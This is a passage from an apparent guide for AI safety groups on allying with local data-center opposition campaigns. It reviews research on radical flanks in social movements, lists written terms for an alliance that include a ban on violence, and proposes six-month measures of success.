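Some evidence suggests that the more extreme part of a movement, which researchers call its radical flank, can help the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics and demands varied, and then about a second group that was always moderate. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was about 69 points when the first group had marched peacefully and 73 when it had damaged property and thrown stones at employees' cars. The difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Extreme demands alone didn't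 significantly change support for the moderates.

The group that used the extreme tactics lost support. In the other experiment, on animal rights, it lost about four times as much as the moderate group gained.

This offers little reassurance to a safety group in an alliance, because the benefit depends on the public seeing two separate groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince people the two are one, the gain could shrink or even reverse. A safety group that shares a platform with a campaign makes it much easier for opponents to blur that distinction.

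Other studies give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested reactions to a British campus protest and an American anti-fracking movement. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in one experiment but only reduced support for the radicals in the other. Two more studies looked at obstruction rather than violence. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after climate activists blocked a British motorway and found signs that the protest helped Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The lab suspects that radical flanks help moderates most in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. Joly found that people disliked mass obstruction but that it didn't significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

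None of these studies is about AI. The AI safety movement is small, and the public is unlikely to know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI. The studies also measure public opinion rather than whether officials change their positions, and Gibson didn't change his. Shooting at a house with a child inside would be wrong even if the public approved of it.

### What to agree on before starting

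A page of written terms is enough for most local alliances. It should cover:

- the shared demand, in one sentence, and any of the campaign's claims the safety group doesn't accept;
- who can speak for the alliance, and a promise that neither side will use the other's name without asking;
- who checks figures before anyone repeats them to officials;
- who decides on a settlement, which should be the residents, with the safety group free to withhold its endorsement but not to sabotage the deal;
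- the amount and source of any money, published before anyone spends it;
- a ban on threats, attacks on people or property, and publishing officials' home addresses, with a named person who will issue a statement the same day if something happens;
- a date for reviewing the arrangement.

The group should also decide in advance what would make it leave. It should leave at once if a partner's leaders excuse an attack or won't condemn one. It should be a little more patient about comments from the public. Transformer reports that strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack on Altman, and the same could happen on any campaign's page. The group should judge a partner by whether its organizers take such comments down.

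A safety group is also justified in leaving, after one private warning, if a partner keeps using a figure it knows is wrong, puts the group's name on a letter the group never saw, or drops the shared demand from its leaflets. If the group's own members are lobbying against a settlement that most of the residents want, the group should withdraw before it does any more damage. Unless there has been violence, it can tell the organizer before announcing its departure and keep the public statement short.

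### Judging the alliance after six months

The group should choose its measures of success based on whether it wants delay, bargaining power or recruits, and write down a target for each measure before it starts.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Has the project been delayed? | The developer has no replacement site | A similar project has permits in the next county |
| Has anyone agreed to limits on AI models? | A signed commitment on testing or access | Promises about water, noise and bills only |
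| Have neighbors joined the work on AI? | People who weren't worried before now come to meetings on AI laws | Only people who were already worried come |
| Do the residents want the group there? | The organizer asks it to stay | The organizer has stopped returning calls |

Recruiting is the easiest of these to misjudge. In Gallup's survey, 13% of people who opposed a local data center cited specific concerns about AI, so a campaign with 200 active neighbors might include about 26 who already have those concerns before the safety group talks to anyone. If 20 people then come to a meeting on AI laws, the group may not have persuaded any of them. It can check by asking people about their concerns on the first sign-up sheet and again six months later. By then, many local moratoria will be close to expiring, and the group will have to decide whether to help with the renewal.
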